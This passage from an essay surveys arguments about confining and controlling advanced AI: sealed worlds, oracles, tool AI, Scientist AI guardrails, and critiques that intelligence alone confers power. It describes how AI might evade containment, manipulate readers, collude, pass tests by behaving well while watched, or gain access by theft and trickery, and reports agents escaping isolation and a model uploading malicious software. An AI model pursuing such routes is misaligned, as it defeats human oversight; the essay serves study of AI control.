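A more serious difficulty is that the law depends on what the AI can actually do, and the keeper knows only the possibilities he has thought of. The gardener's heater has no setting for a hailstone coming through the roof. In *The Evolved Radio* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe an experiment in which a computer searched by trial and error for a circuit that would produce a steady oscillation. One successful circuit turned out to be a radio receiver that picked up a signal from nearby computers, using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial. Nobody had listed radio reception among the things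 the circuit could do, and the search found it without any understanding of radio.

The system that confines an AI need not be intelligent, but its designer has to anticipate everything that matters, and a more intelligent AI is more likely to find what the designer missed. Chin and colleagues add that a regulator can lack variety in time and reach as well as in strength, so it may have the right response but use it too late or in the wrong place. Defenders of confinement can answer that a small, simple environment has far fewer overlooked possibilities than the outside world. Their proposals differ mainly in how they keep the environment small.

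### Sealed worlds and oracles

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that people should first develop advanced AI inside virtual worlds, without letting it know about the world outside. The AI could do many things there, but any damage it did, such as destroying a city, would be confined to the simulation. Its ignorance would also protect people, since it could hardly plan to manipulate programmers it didn't know existed.

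Chalmers called the ideal form of confinement a "leakproof singularity", in which no information passes in either direction. He recognized that a sealed virtual world would be useless unless people observed it, and that observing it would let information out. He still thought virtual worlds were worth using at first, because people could study how AI systems behave before deciding whether to give them access to the real world. An AI in a virtual world could prove theorems, because arithmetic is the same in both worlds, but it could not cure malaria without information about mosquitoes.

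An oracle gets more information about the real world, and people read its answers. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. The danger comes from how its answers affect readers. Suppose a regulator asks an oracle whether a certain bank will fail this year. If it answers yes and the answer gets out, depositors will withdraw their money and the bank will fail. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has a reason to predict that a sound bank will fail.

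Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove that reason in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). On some randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic process later compares it with what happened. Only those occasions count toward the oracle's reward. Its best answer about the bank is then its honest estimate of what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. People read the answers on the other occasions, but the oracle gets no reward for influencing them.

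The design is ingenious, but it works only for questions whose answers a machine can later score without anyone having read them. "Will this bank fail?" qualifies, but "How should we rescue it?" does not, because nobody can find out whether a rescue plan is good unless someone reads it. The design also assumes that the oracle pursues the reward its designers defined and has not picked up some other goal in training.

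### Tools and bounded services

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about AI had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Tools and agents both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given the available data, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to the user along with its likely results and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps. If a user doesn't like a route that takes the motorway, she picks another, and the program does nothing to steer her back.

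Karnofsky thought that this might remain true of much more capable software, and that people could use a very capable tool to investigate whether an agent would be safe before building one. Unlike a bare oracle, his tool shows the user how it reached its recommendation, which helps her as long as she can follow the explanation.

Eric Drexler, whose earlier ideas about confinement Vinge had criticized, questioned whether superhuman ability would have to come in a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future of comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each perform a limited task with limited time and resources. If a city wanted a metro line, one service might forecast passenger numbers, another might draft the tunnels, and a third might look for faults in the drafts. Officials would choose between the results. Each service could be far better at its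 task than any human engineer, but none would spend ten years pursuing the goal of getting the metro built.

Drexler applied the same reasoning to AI research. Proposing a new design, gathering training data and testing the result are separate tasks, and separate services could do them under human direction. AI could then improve very quickly without any AI having improvement as its goal, whereas the usual story of an intelligence explosion has one AI rewriting itself.

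The arrangement depends on the services remaining separate in practice. Bengio and his co-authors have warned that even narrow AIs might collude. Drexler thought that people could prevent this by using systems with different designs, training and tasks, and by having some of them look for faults in the work of others. A collection of services can also behave like an agent even if none of the services is one, just as a bank pursues profit even if none of its clerks cares about profit. If the city let its services commission work from each other without officials' approval, it would have something close to an agent for building metros.

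In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines tool AI as AI that does not combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Humans are unusual in combining all three, and he thinks an AI that did so could replace them. A system with only two can still be very useful. A Go program is intelligent but can do only one thing, and a chatbot can discuss almost anything but responds only when someone types. Aguirre thinks people can develop tools like these and combine them into larger systems under human oversight, provided that each tool is as controllable as its capability requires. He expects such tools to be highly disruptive, but in ways that societies can govern.

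Aguirre's category is wider than tool AI as most people use the term. It includes self-driving cars, which are agents with a narrow job. Its boundary is also as easy to cross as the one between tools and agents, since anyone with an intelligent, general model can give it more autonomy. He therefore relies on law as much as engineering to keep the three properties apart.

### Scientist AI

Most of these proposals give little detail on how a developer would ensure that a very intelligent system had no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, tried to fill that gap with Scientist AI, a design meant to explain and predict events without preferring any outcome. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as an architectural bet that developers can direct growing capability into explanation and away from open-ended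 agency.

Bengio and colleagues think that to be a dangerous agent, an AI needs intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be very intelligent but has no affordances. The researchers argue that removing any one of the three should prevent most ways of losing control. For extra safety, their design removes goals and also restricts affordances.

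They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous has no goal if it learns only to match the evidence. It would acquire a preference if its designer made one of the two labels count double.

Scientist AI has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories that could explain the data and weights each one by how well it fits the data and how short it is. Before the data are considered, a theory that is ten bits longer than another is about a thousand times less probable. The inference machine then uses all the weighted theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is true.

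Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally simple and fit the trial data equally well. One predicts that 20 percent of patients will suffer liver damage, and the other predicts that none will. Ordinary training can leave a neural network relying on just one of these theories, so it might confidently predict no liver damage. Scientist AI should weigh both theories equally and give a patient's risk as 10 percent. In principle, each question has one correct probability, given the data and the weight each theory had at the start, so the system has no room to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. In practice, a neural network can only approximate that probability.

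The idea resembles an oracle, but most work on oracles is about how to contain a superintelligence that has already been trained. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead propose training the AI in confinement so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. They rely on two features of the training.

One part of the Scientist AI proposal is contextualization, which means training the system on records of who said what. Ordinary language models learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe, which Scientist AI would treat as evidence that the company said so, leaving the product's safety as a separate question. Likewise, it would treat a letter from a man begging for his life as something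 to explain, and would have no reason to adopt his wish to live.

The other is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the system for what its answers bring about. The system learns from a fixed body of data. If its forecast of a bank failure caused a panic that made the bank fail, the failure would not improve its score. It can still predict what would happen if someone published the forecast, because that is another question about the world.

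Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step, where the system's own forecasts affect which way it goes. They show that a fully consequence-invariant predictor could not steer the number toward 10 from both sides, because any pull toward 10 on one side of zero must have a matching pull toward −10 on the other. But it could steer the number toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the situation having suitable symmetries, and they have not analyzed how far realistic situations have them. They require only the training process to be invariant, because an imperfectly trained predictor almost certainly won't be invariant itself.

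### How safe Scientist AI would be

A predictor only estimates probabilities, so a separate program would take any actions. If that program proposed installing a software update, the predictor would estimate how much the update would raise the probability of a harm specified by the designers, compared with doing nothing. If the increase was too large, the program would not install the update. This method works when doing nothing is safe, but it works less well in places like an intensive care unit, where doing nothing can be dangerous. The designers accept that such cases need separate analysis.

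The central result of the 2026 paper is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

All possible predictors can be sorted into groups by their training score. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any group, and training can make dangerous ones at most a hundred times more common, the probability of getting one is at most 1 in 10,000. The proof takes only a few lines, and the dispute is about whether the two numbers are small.

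Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each user. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training doesn't reward harm, so it could favor dangerous predictors only by accident.

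The paper stresses that the chatbot figure is only an illustration and that its theorem does not assume independence. This matters because errors can have a common cause. A predictor with one mistaken assumption, that flattering lonely people is harmless, might make thousands of the errors at once. The share of dangerous predictors could then be much closer to one in a hundred than to the tiny chatbot figure. Nobody can compute either number directly, and the paper accepts that experiments could refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small but could not establish it.

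The theorem also covers only misalignment that arises within a single predictor. It doesn't cover mistakes from lack of data, deliberate misuse, attacks by people who feed the predictor misleading questions, or agents that people build on top of it. So it is best understood as an argument that one source of danger would be rare if certain assumptions hold.

Nobody seems to have tested the full design yet, and LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper lists what contextualization must achieve but does not give a complete algorithm for it, and leaves much of the empirical work for later. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. Canada and Germany are also backing LawZero with C$300 million, which will pay for more researchers and computers, according to BetaKit's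 *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These will be guardrails that estimate the risk of harm from another AI's proposed action and block the action if the risk is too high. The 2025 research plan was to make early guardrails by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, and to train a Scientist AI from scratch only in the longer term. A successful fine-tuned guardrail would be welcome, but it would be little evidence for the theorem, which is about a different training process.

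Unlike a physical barrier, a guardrail also has to judge whether an action is harmful, so Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests a variant called Engineer AI that would partly avoid this requirement. Engineer AI would design devices or programs and supply proofs that they were safe, and ordinary software would check the proofs. Checking a symbolic proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker could be far less intelligent than the designer. But a proof about a bridge applies to the real bridge only if the description of the river, the steel and the traffic is correct.

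### Yudkowsky's objection that planning is most of the work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticizing, answered him in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He thought the step that separates a tool from an agent mattered much less than Karnofsky supposed, because most of the difficulty and danger is in the planning.

A route planner seems harmless because it considers only roads, and its user knows what a twenty-minute drive is. If a health ministry asked a superhuman planner how to eliminate malaria, the planner would have to search an enormous range of possible actions and predict how people would respond to them. It would also have to find ways around opposition, because a plan that parliament would block is a bad plan. By the time it printed its recommendation, it would have done most of what an agent would do, and the ministry would only have to carry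 out the instructions.

The ministry also can't rely on the planner to point out what is wrong with the plan. Any large plan has too many side effects for anyone to read a full list. To report the ones that matter, the planner has to know what people care about. Getting an AI to understand this and act on it is a large part of the problem with agents, and Yudkowsky argues that calling the system a tool doesn't solve it.

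Defenders of tools can reply that the remaining step, acting on the plan, is the one that involves power. The planner may be like the structural engineer in prison, who can design a bridge but cannot order the steel. The ministry can reject the plan, try part of it in one district, or ask a different system to criticize it. A planner that ranks plans on request also need not have the goal of getting them adopted. The reply is reasonable, but it is weaker when the officials cannot understand the plan or have learned that the planner is nearly always right.

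Drexler's services are a better reply, because no single system has to produce the whole plan. The ministry could ask one system for candidate vaccines, another for the toxicity of each, and a third for the cost of delivering them. No system would need to model parliament. Scientist AI similarly separates a generator that proposes ideas from a neutral estimator that assesses them. But people have to divide up the problem themselves, and may miss solutions that a single planner would find.

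Yudkowsky is right that it takes little to turn a tool into an agent. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could do this even with Scientist AI, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, and reporting the results back. They propose to guard against this by using the system itself as a guardrail, along with legal controls on who may use it and how. A tool can therefore become dangerous if someone misuses it, but someone worried about escape would need to show that a tool would turn itself into an agent, which doesn't follow from the concession.

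### Gwern's objection that agents will win

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that tools might be safe, but people will not stick to them because agents are better.

Part of his argument is about cost and speed. A program that recommends trades to a human broker will lose money to one that trades by itself, because the price will have moved before the broker finishes reading. Wherever speed matters or human attention is expensive, competitors can save money by removing the person who checks the tool's output.

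Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A tool that diagnoses illness has to work with whatever test results it receives, while an agent can order the test that would best distinguish between the two most likely diseases. When learning and reasoning, a system also has to choose which examples to study, which calculations to run and when to stop. These are all actions, and a system that learns to choose them well should outperform one that leaves them to a human or a fixed rule.

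Events since 2016 have mostly supported his prediction. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that major companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". Bengio and colleagues, who want non-agentic systems to succeed, agree that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for more autonomous AIs.

Gwern's claim about intelligence is easier to answer than his claim about cost. A system can choose which test to run next without having any long-term goal in the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that people can turn probabilistic predictions into experimental designs, for example by picking the experiment whose result would most reduce uncertainty. The choice then follows an explicit rule that people can inspect. Such a system is an agent only in a very limited sense, and it might recover much of the advantage Gwern describes in science, though it would not help the broker.

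For cases like the broker's, defenders of tools mostly propose to change the rules of the competition. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would protect makers of more limited tools from that liability. A company that used an agent might then save some salaries but risk ruinous lawsuits. He would also cap developers' computing power, which he thinks is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only solution to the race, and hope that countries will agree more easily if they can get most of the benefits of AI from something safer. If governments do none of this, Gwern's argument seems correct, and the existence of safe tools would not stop companies from turning to agents.

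LawZero's guardrail avoids part of the problem because it doesn't have to replace agents. The Logic reports that the immediate goal is something companies could attach to the models they already have, and a company might buy it for the same reason it buys insurance. But the guardrail then has to keep up with the agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* observes that most attempts to make AI safe by design depart significantly from the standard way of training the most capable models. If that makes Scientist AI slower to improve, each new generation of agents could be more capable than the guardrail meant to judge it.

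## The case that intelligence does not decide who holds power

A third group doubts that intelligence alone would let an AI take much power. They think power comes from access, resources, knowledge and institutions, so a machine that surpassed people only in intelligence would not rule anyone.

In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski used two examples with animals to argue that intelligence does not decide who holds power. He first imagined Albert Einstein trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Einstein is far more intelligent than the cat, but he can't talk it into going, and if he picks it up, he is relying on physical strength and the cat can claw him. The other example was Australia's 1932 campaign against emus, in which soldiers with machine guns tried to cull the birds that were damaging farmers' wheat. The emus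 scattered, most survived, and the army withdrew.

Both stories show that the more intelligent side can lose a particular contest, but they are weaker evidence about who holds power. Owners do get their cats to the vet, for example by leaving the carrier open for a week with food in it, and they decide whether the cats will ever have kittens. The emus did worse later, when a government bounty led hunters to kill tens of thousands of them and farmers put up fences. But bounties and fences require money, land and a government as well as thought. This supports Cegłowski's broader complaint that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a property of single minds, when much of human ability is spread across a whole civilization.

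*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, similarly argues that people should see large models mainly as a technology for using information that others have gathered, like writing or print, and not as intelligent agents. This describes a chatbot well, but it fits an agent with a browser and a bank card less well because the agent also acts on the information.

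### Capability and power in "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform economies over several decades. They reject treating AI as a separate species. They think people can and should keep control of it as a tool, and that doing so will not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

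Narayanan and Kapoor start by replacing intelligence with capability and power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. A hunter of 50,000 years ago had much the same brain as a modern surveyor, but the surveyor has satellite maps and bulldozers. Human power has grown enormously while the brain has hardly changed, so they attribute that power to tools and knowledge, which now include AI.

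An AI should be compared with people who can use it, not with people working unaided. If a new model can find tax fraud better than any inspector, the inspectors can use the model too. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the distinction between capability and power to the path from a capable AI to a loss of control. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish thinks their diagram of this path captures the central disagreement. People who worry about superintelligence treat a more capable model as more or less automatically more powerful, so they concentrate on what a powerful AI would do. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can intervene earlier, by deciding how much power a capable model gets. They expect organizations to give an AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less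 important work. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as fast as possible stole them from a shop, its owners would redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

A person who has to approve every action an AI takes tends to start approving without checking, or loses business to a competitor who skips the approvals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor a wider set of controls. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, these include auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and least privilege. A circuit breaker halts a system automatically when something abnormal happens, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its task requires, so a program that schedules hospital appointments can't open medical records.

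One reply is that people with AI tools may do worse than AI alone. For some years after computers surpassed the best chess players, a strong human working with a program could still beat the program alone. Now the human mostly weakens the program's play. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is far ahead in chess, but think that few real tasks resemble it. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

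The blogger Scott Alexander objected that human abilities evolved on the savanna, where survival did not depend on forecasting elections, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim was about people using tools. They think a team with polling data and modest software can already extract nearly all the available information, and that more computation will not help much because the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves.

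Later results have made the prediction about persuasion less certain. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interests, so the prediction may still hold as worded.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor later conceded

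Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They said that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model that became twice as good at designing drugs would still need a regulator to approve each one. They also repeated that people can control AI without aligning it, and wrote that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard."

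The guide concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. This is awkward because the main text says that self-improvement would leave the external limits in place. If so, self-improvement should make little difference to the argument. The footnote seems to allow that a sufficiently capable AI might find ways around those limits.

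The concession matters more now than when they made it. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. Anthropic (September 2026) has since reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so this is some way short of an AI improving itself unaided, but "nowhere near" is now hard to defend. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 458* that if AI advances as much as he expects, nobody will be able to treat it as a normal technology.

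In 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to isolate them, which also weakens the claim that control is not particularly hard. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was an ordinary security failure with an ordinary fix. That is a fair answer to one incident, but they would still have to concede that a leading developer found control harder than they suggested.

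### Why long-term planning may bring little advantage

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the Harvard computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accepted that AI would surpass people at many short tasks. But they thought that taking over the world would require superior long-term planning, and that greater intelligence helps less the further ahead one looks.

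Barak and Edelman reasoned that the world is partly chaotic, so small unknowns grow into large ones. Suppose two advisers are predicting an election campaign, and any error in their picture of the race doubles every week. If one adviser's picture starts out a thousand times more accurate, her forecasts stay useful for only about ten weeks longer, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. If it starts out a million times more accurate, they stay useful for about twenty weeks longer. Barak and Edelman also pointed out that the people who run countries and large companies are not usually the most brilliant people in them.

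Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they then compared AI with people who use AI, rather than with unaided people. An AI with long-term ambitions would face people who had their own AI systems for short tasks such as writing software or finding security flaws. The two sides would be roughly equal on short tasks, and the AI would have a small advantage on long ones.

But a planner can prepare for a future it can't predict. A family that saves money and stays on good terms with its neighbors will cope better with a fire, an illness or a lost job without foreseeing any of them. An AI that acquired money, computers and allies would be better placed in most futures, and it could acquire them through the kind of short tasks that Barak and Edelman expected AI to do well. Their comparison also requires that people can trust their own AI systems. If a bank uses one model to detect intrusions by another copy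 of the same model, the bank may not be able to rely on the detecting model.

Barak and Edelman thought developers could get many of the benefits of AI from systems with short-term goals. That may still be true, but developers have increasingly chosen to build agents that do long tasks on their own. Their point about chaos does not depend on this choice, and is still a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI foresees every human countermove years in advance.

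### What Archimedes could not have discovered

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, illustrates the limits of intelligence without knowledge by asking why Archimedes did not discover relativity. Archimedes worked out the law of the lever and came close to inventing calculus, so he was probably about as brilliant as Einstein. But he had no algebraic notation, detailed records of how the planets move, or experiments on the speed of light. If the road from prehistory to relativity had a thousand steps, Luuk would put Archimedes at about step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. No amount of intelligence would have taken Archimedes the rest of the way to relativity in one lifetime.

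Luuk concludes that a superintelligence would also start from what its contemporaries know, and would have to wait for experiments to learn more. A new drug takes days or weeks to synthesize and years to go through clinical trials, no matter who designed it.

The analogy works for discoveries that nobody is close to making, but it is less reassuring about what an AI could do with existing knowledge, since a model trained on much of what people have written starts far past step 150. It may also draw useful conclusions from facts that people have never put together. Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from little evidence. Luuk answers that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't know it existed until they detected it in 2012. But most of those who seek power don't need that kind of certainty, because they can act on a good guess, as a general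 can.

To estimate how much intelligence speeds up discovery, Luuk simulated agents that choose which hypotheses to test. With probability $\beta$, an agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction $r$ of the hypotheses would turn out to be useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a $\beta$ of 0.9. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, the ordinary agent picks a useful one 19 percent of the time and the superintelligent agent 91 percent, so the superintelligent agent progresses nearly five times as fast. If half are useful, it progresses less than twice as fast, because even a random guess is right half the time. As useful hypotheses become very rare, the advantage approaches but never exceeds a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

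Luuk thinks this is a problem for people who expect a sudden takeover, because intelligence adds little speed on easy problems, and on hard ones the superintelligence still has to wait for its tests. In digital simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to finish. It needed 902 when each test took a hundred times longer, as a physical experiment might. Adding compulsory approvals to the digital simulations cut the superintelligent agent's lead over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because both had to wait equally long for each approval.

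The limit of nine is less informative than it looks, because it depends on the two values Luuk chose. The simulations also included an agent with a $\beta$ of 0.0009, for which the limit is a thousand, and the superintelligent agent outperformed it by a factor of up to 82. Nobody knows whether people would be more like that agent or the ordinary one when compared with a real superintelligence. The model also assumes that a test takes every agent the same time, whereas a better scientist often thinks of a quicker test. The finding about waiting is more robust, though Luuk accepts that waiting offers much less protection where everything happens inside computers.

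### Intelligence, knowledge and access in one formula

Luuk's formula for an agent's impact on the world rests on four axioms:

1. Without relevant knowledge, extra intelligence has little effect.
2. Without any way to act or communicate, neither intelligence nor knowledge has much effect.
3. Someone with enough authority or access can have a large effect without understanding much.
4. Someone with good instructions can get results without being very intelligent.

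The third axiom describes an heir of ordinary ability who inherits a dictatorship and ruins the country. The fourth describes a cook who follows a recipe. Luuk combines the axioms as

$$\text{impact} = IKC + KC + C$$

where $I$ is intelligence, $K$ is knowledge and $C$ is what Luuk calls control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. By control Luuk means the actions a system can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access, so "access" is a clearer word for it. The first term is what an agent achieves by working things out, the second is what it achieves by following known procedures, and the third is the effect of access alone.

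Suppose a brilliant AI in a sealed laboratory can send its keepers only short answers, while a mediocre program runs a region's electricity grid. With invented but plausible scores, the formula gives these results:

| System | $I$ | $K$ | $C$ | $IKC$ | $KC$ | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant AI in the laboratory | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.052 |
| Mediocre program running the grid | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.320 | 1.184 |
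| Brilliant AI after it gains access | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1.300 |

The mediocre program has about 23 times the impact of the confined AI, so Luuk wants governments and companies to restrict what AI systems can do and what secrets they can read, rather than limit their intelligence.

The conclusion is built into the formula, so the formula can't be evidence for it. If knowledge and access stay fixed, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 never increases impact by more than half, whereas doubling access always doubles it. Different weights would give a different answer. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device and not a calibrated law, and it is useful as one because people who use it have to say which of the three factors worries them. The formula also measures impact, not success. A toddler at the controls of the grid would score highly on access and have a large impact, but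 would not be in control of anything in Chin and colleagues' sense.

The more serious problem, shown in the third row of the table, is that the formula describes one moment, while the dominance argument is about what an intelligent system does next. If intelligence helps an AI gain access, a low access score may not last. An AI could gain access in at least four ways.

An AI could earn access by doing good work. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on organizations to give more access only to systems that have proved reliable, but a system that behaved well because it was being tested would also pass. An AI could buy access if it could make money online and use it to rent computers or hire people, or it could steal access by breaking into systems or tricking employees. People could also grant it access because an AI that can act is more useful to them than one that can only advise.

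Luuk's answer is mostly about theft and trickery. If moving a large sum takes two officials who verify each other's identity separately, deceiving one of them is not enough. Requiring people to turn physical keys also slows down a fast-thinking attacker, which Luuk calls putting "physics in the loop." Luuk accepts that confinement would be futile if, as some people hold, every complex system has a flaw and a superintelligence would find it, but notes that the AI would also have to obtain the means to exploit the flaw and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all this depends on the particular system.

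This is a reasonable answer for a bank vault or a missile silo, where people already put up with delays. It is weaker for the many businesses where delays cost money, and Luuk acknowledges that commercial pressure works against approvals. So the formula supports the conclusion that intelligence has little effect without access, but this protects people only as long as they keep access scarce.

### Whether a machine would want to dominate

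An AI able to gain power might not want it. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that people mistakenly link intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two occur together in humans. Humans descend from social primates that competed for rank, and the winners had more offspring. AI has no such ancestry, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for it to want supremacy unless someone designed it to. LeCun has made the same point with orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling one another. Bales reports in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous."

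Zador and LeCun are probably right that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire for rank. But as Carlsmith and others argue, an AI may seek power because power is useful for its other goals, like the blood-service agent that seeks a bigger budget. Mythos 5 need not have wanted to rule anything when it uploaded its malicious software package. The argument from ancestry has also weakened since 2019, because language models may pick up human drives from the writing they imitate.

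How strongly an AI would pursue power is a separate question from how useful power would be to it. Bales takes the possibility of AI gaining great power seriously enough to write about the consequences, but he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

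## The case that people will hand over control without any escape

Defenders of the fourth position expect people to give AI systems more and more of the work of running firms, governments and daily life, because each task goes better that way. Eventually people will be unable to do without the systems or change what the systems do. This could happen even if no AI wanted power or disobeyed. Butler's machines and Wiener's Greek slaves had already gained influence by being useful, and later writers have tried to explain why people might not stop the process.

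### The master who needs his servant

The philosophical source of this argument is a short passage in G. W. F. Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). Two people fight because each wants the other to acknowledge him as a free being. One gives in out of fear of death and becomes the other's bondsman, or slave. The bondsman then works on things, and the master enjoys them. Hegel argues that the master, who wanted to be independent, ends up with the opposite, because he now deals with the world only through someone else's labor and is acknowledged only by someone he doesn't regard as an equal. Meanwhile, the bondsman discovers through his work that he has a "mind of his own".

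In *What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Saunders objects that "depends" has a weak sense and a substantial one. Someone who kicks Saunders's bicycle whenever he walks past depends on Saunders for the chance to do it, but this is hardly a weakness. A master who relies on a slave for his dinner depends on him more substantially, though perhaps not very deeply if he could cook but prefers not to. Either way, the master may not mind being dependent. Saunders cites Frantz Fanon, who described a master who laughs at the slave's consciousness and wants work from him rather than recognition.

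Like Fanon's master, most people who use AI want the work done and don't need the machine's respect, so Hegel's point about recognition hardly applies. Hegel's point about labor is more relevant, but how much it matters depends on whether people could still do the work themselves.

Mark Coeckelbergh applied Hegel's argument to automation in *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015). Responding to warnings that robots would enslave humans, he argued that the main problem was that humans would remain masters, but "vulnerable, alienated, and automated" ones. They would rely heavily on their machines and lose direct contact with the material world. He doesn't count supervising a machine as work in the relevant sense, but he does count repairing one, because it takes know-how. Likewise, a surgeon who operates through a robot keeps more of her connection to the task than one who leaves the operation to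 the robot. Coeckelbergh also questions his own argument, including its vocabulary of masters and slaves, but thinks it still draws useful attention to what automation does to relations between humans, for example through unemployment.

Aviation provides some evidence that dependence on automation can deepen. *The Tools of Their Tools*, a New Atlantis article that discusses the writer Nicholas Carr, reports decades of evidence that pilots who mostly monitor automated systems can lose some of their manual flying skills. A pilot who at first only prefers the autopilot may come to need it. The article also accepts that automation has tended to make flying safer, which is a good reason for airlines to keep using it.

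However, dependence alone does not reverse power. Slaveholding families relied on enslaved people's work for generations and stayed in charge, because the people doing the work could rarely withhold it. An AI that always obeys never withholds its work. So Hegel's argument may explain how a master becomes helpless, but something more than dependence is needed for the master to lose control over what happens.

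### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing part of the case by considering dependence in the other direction, that of social systems on people. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because none of them has been able to run without people. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the paper suggests that being needed may matter more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

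Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and for over a century about 60 percent of GDP has gone to pay for labor. Someone can buy coffee every morning because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If an AI does her work for less, she loses her income, and businesses have less reason to supply her with coffee. This could be hard to see coming, because rising wages would not rule it out. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything.

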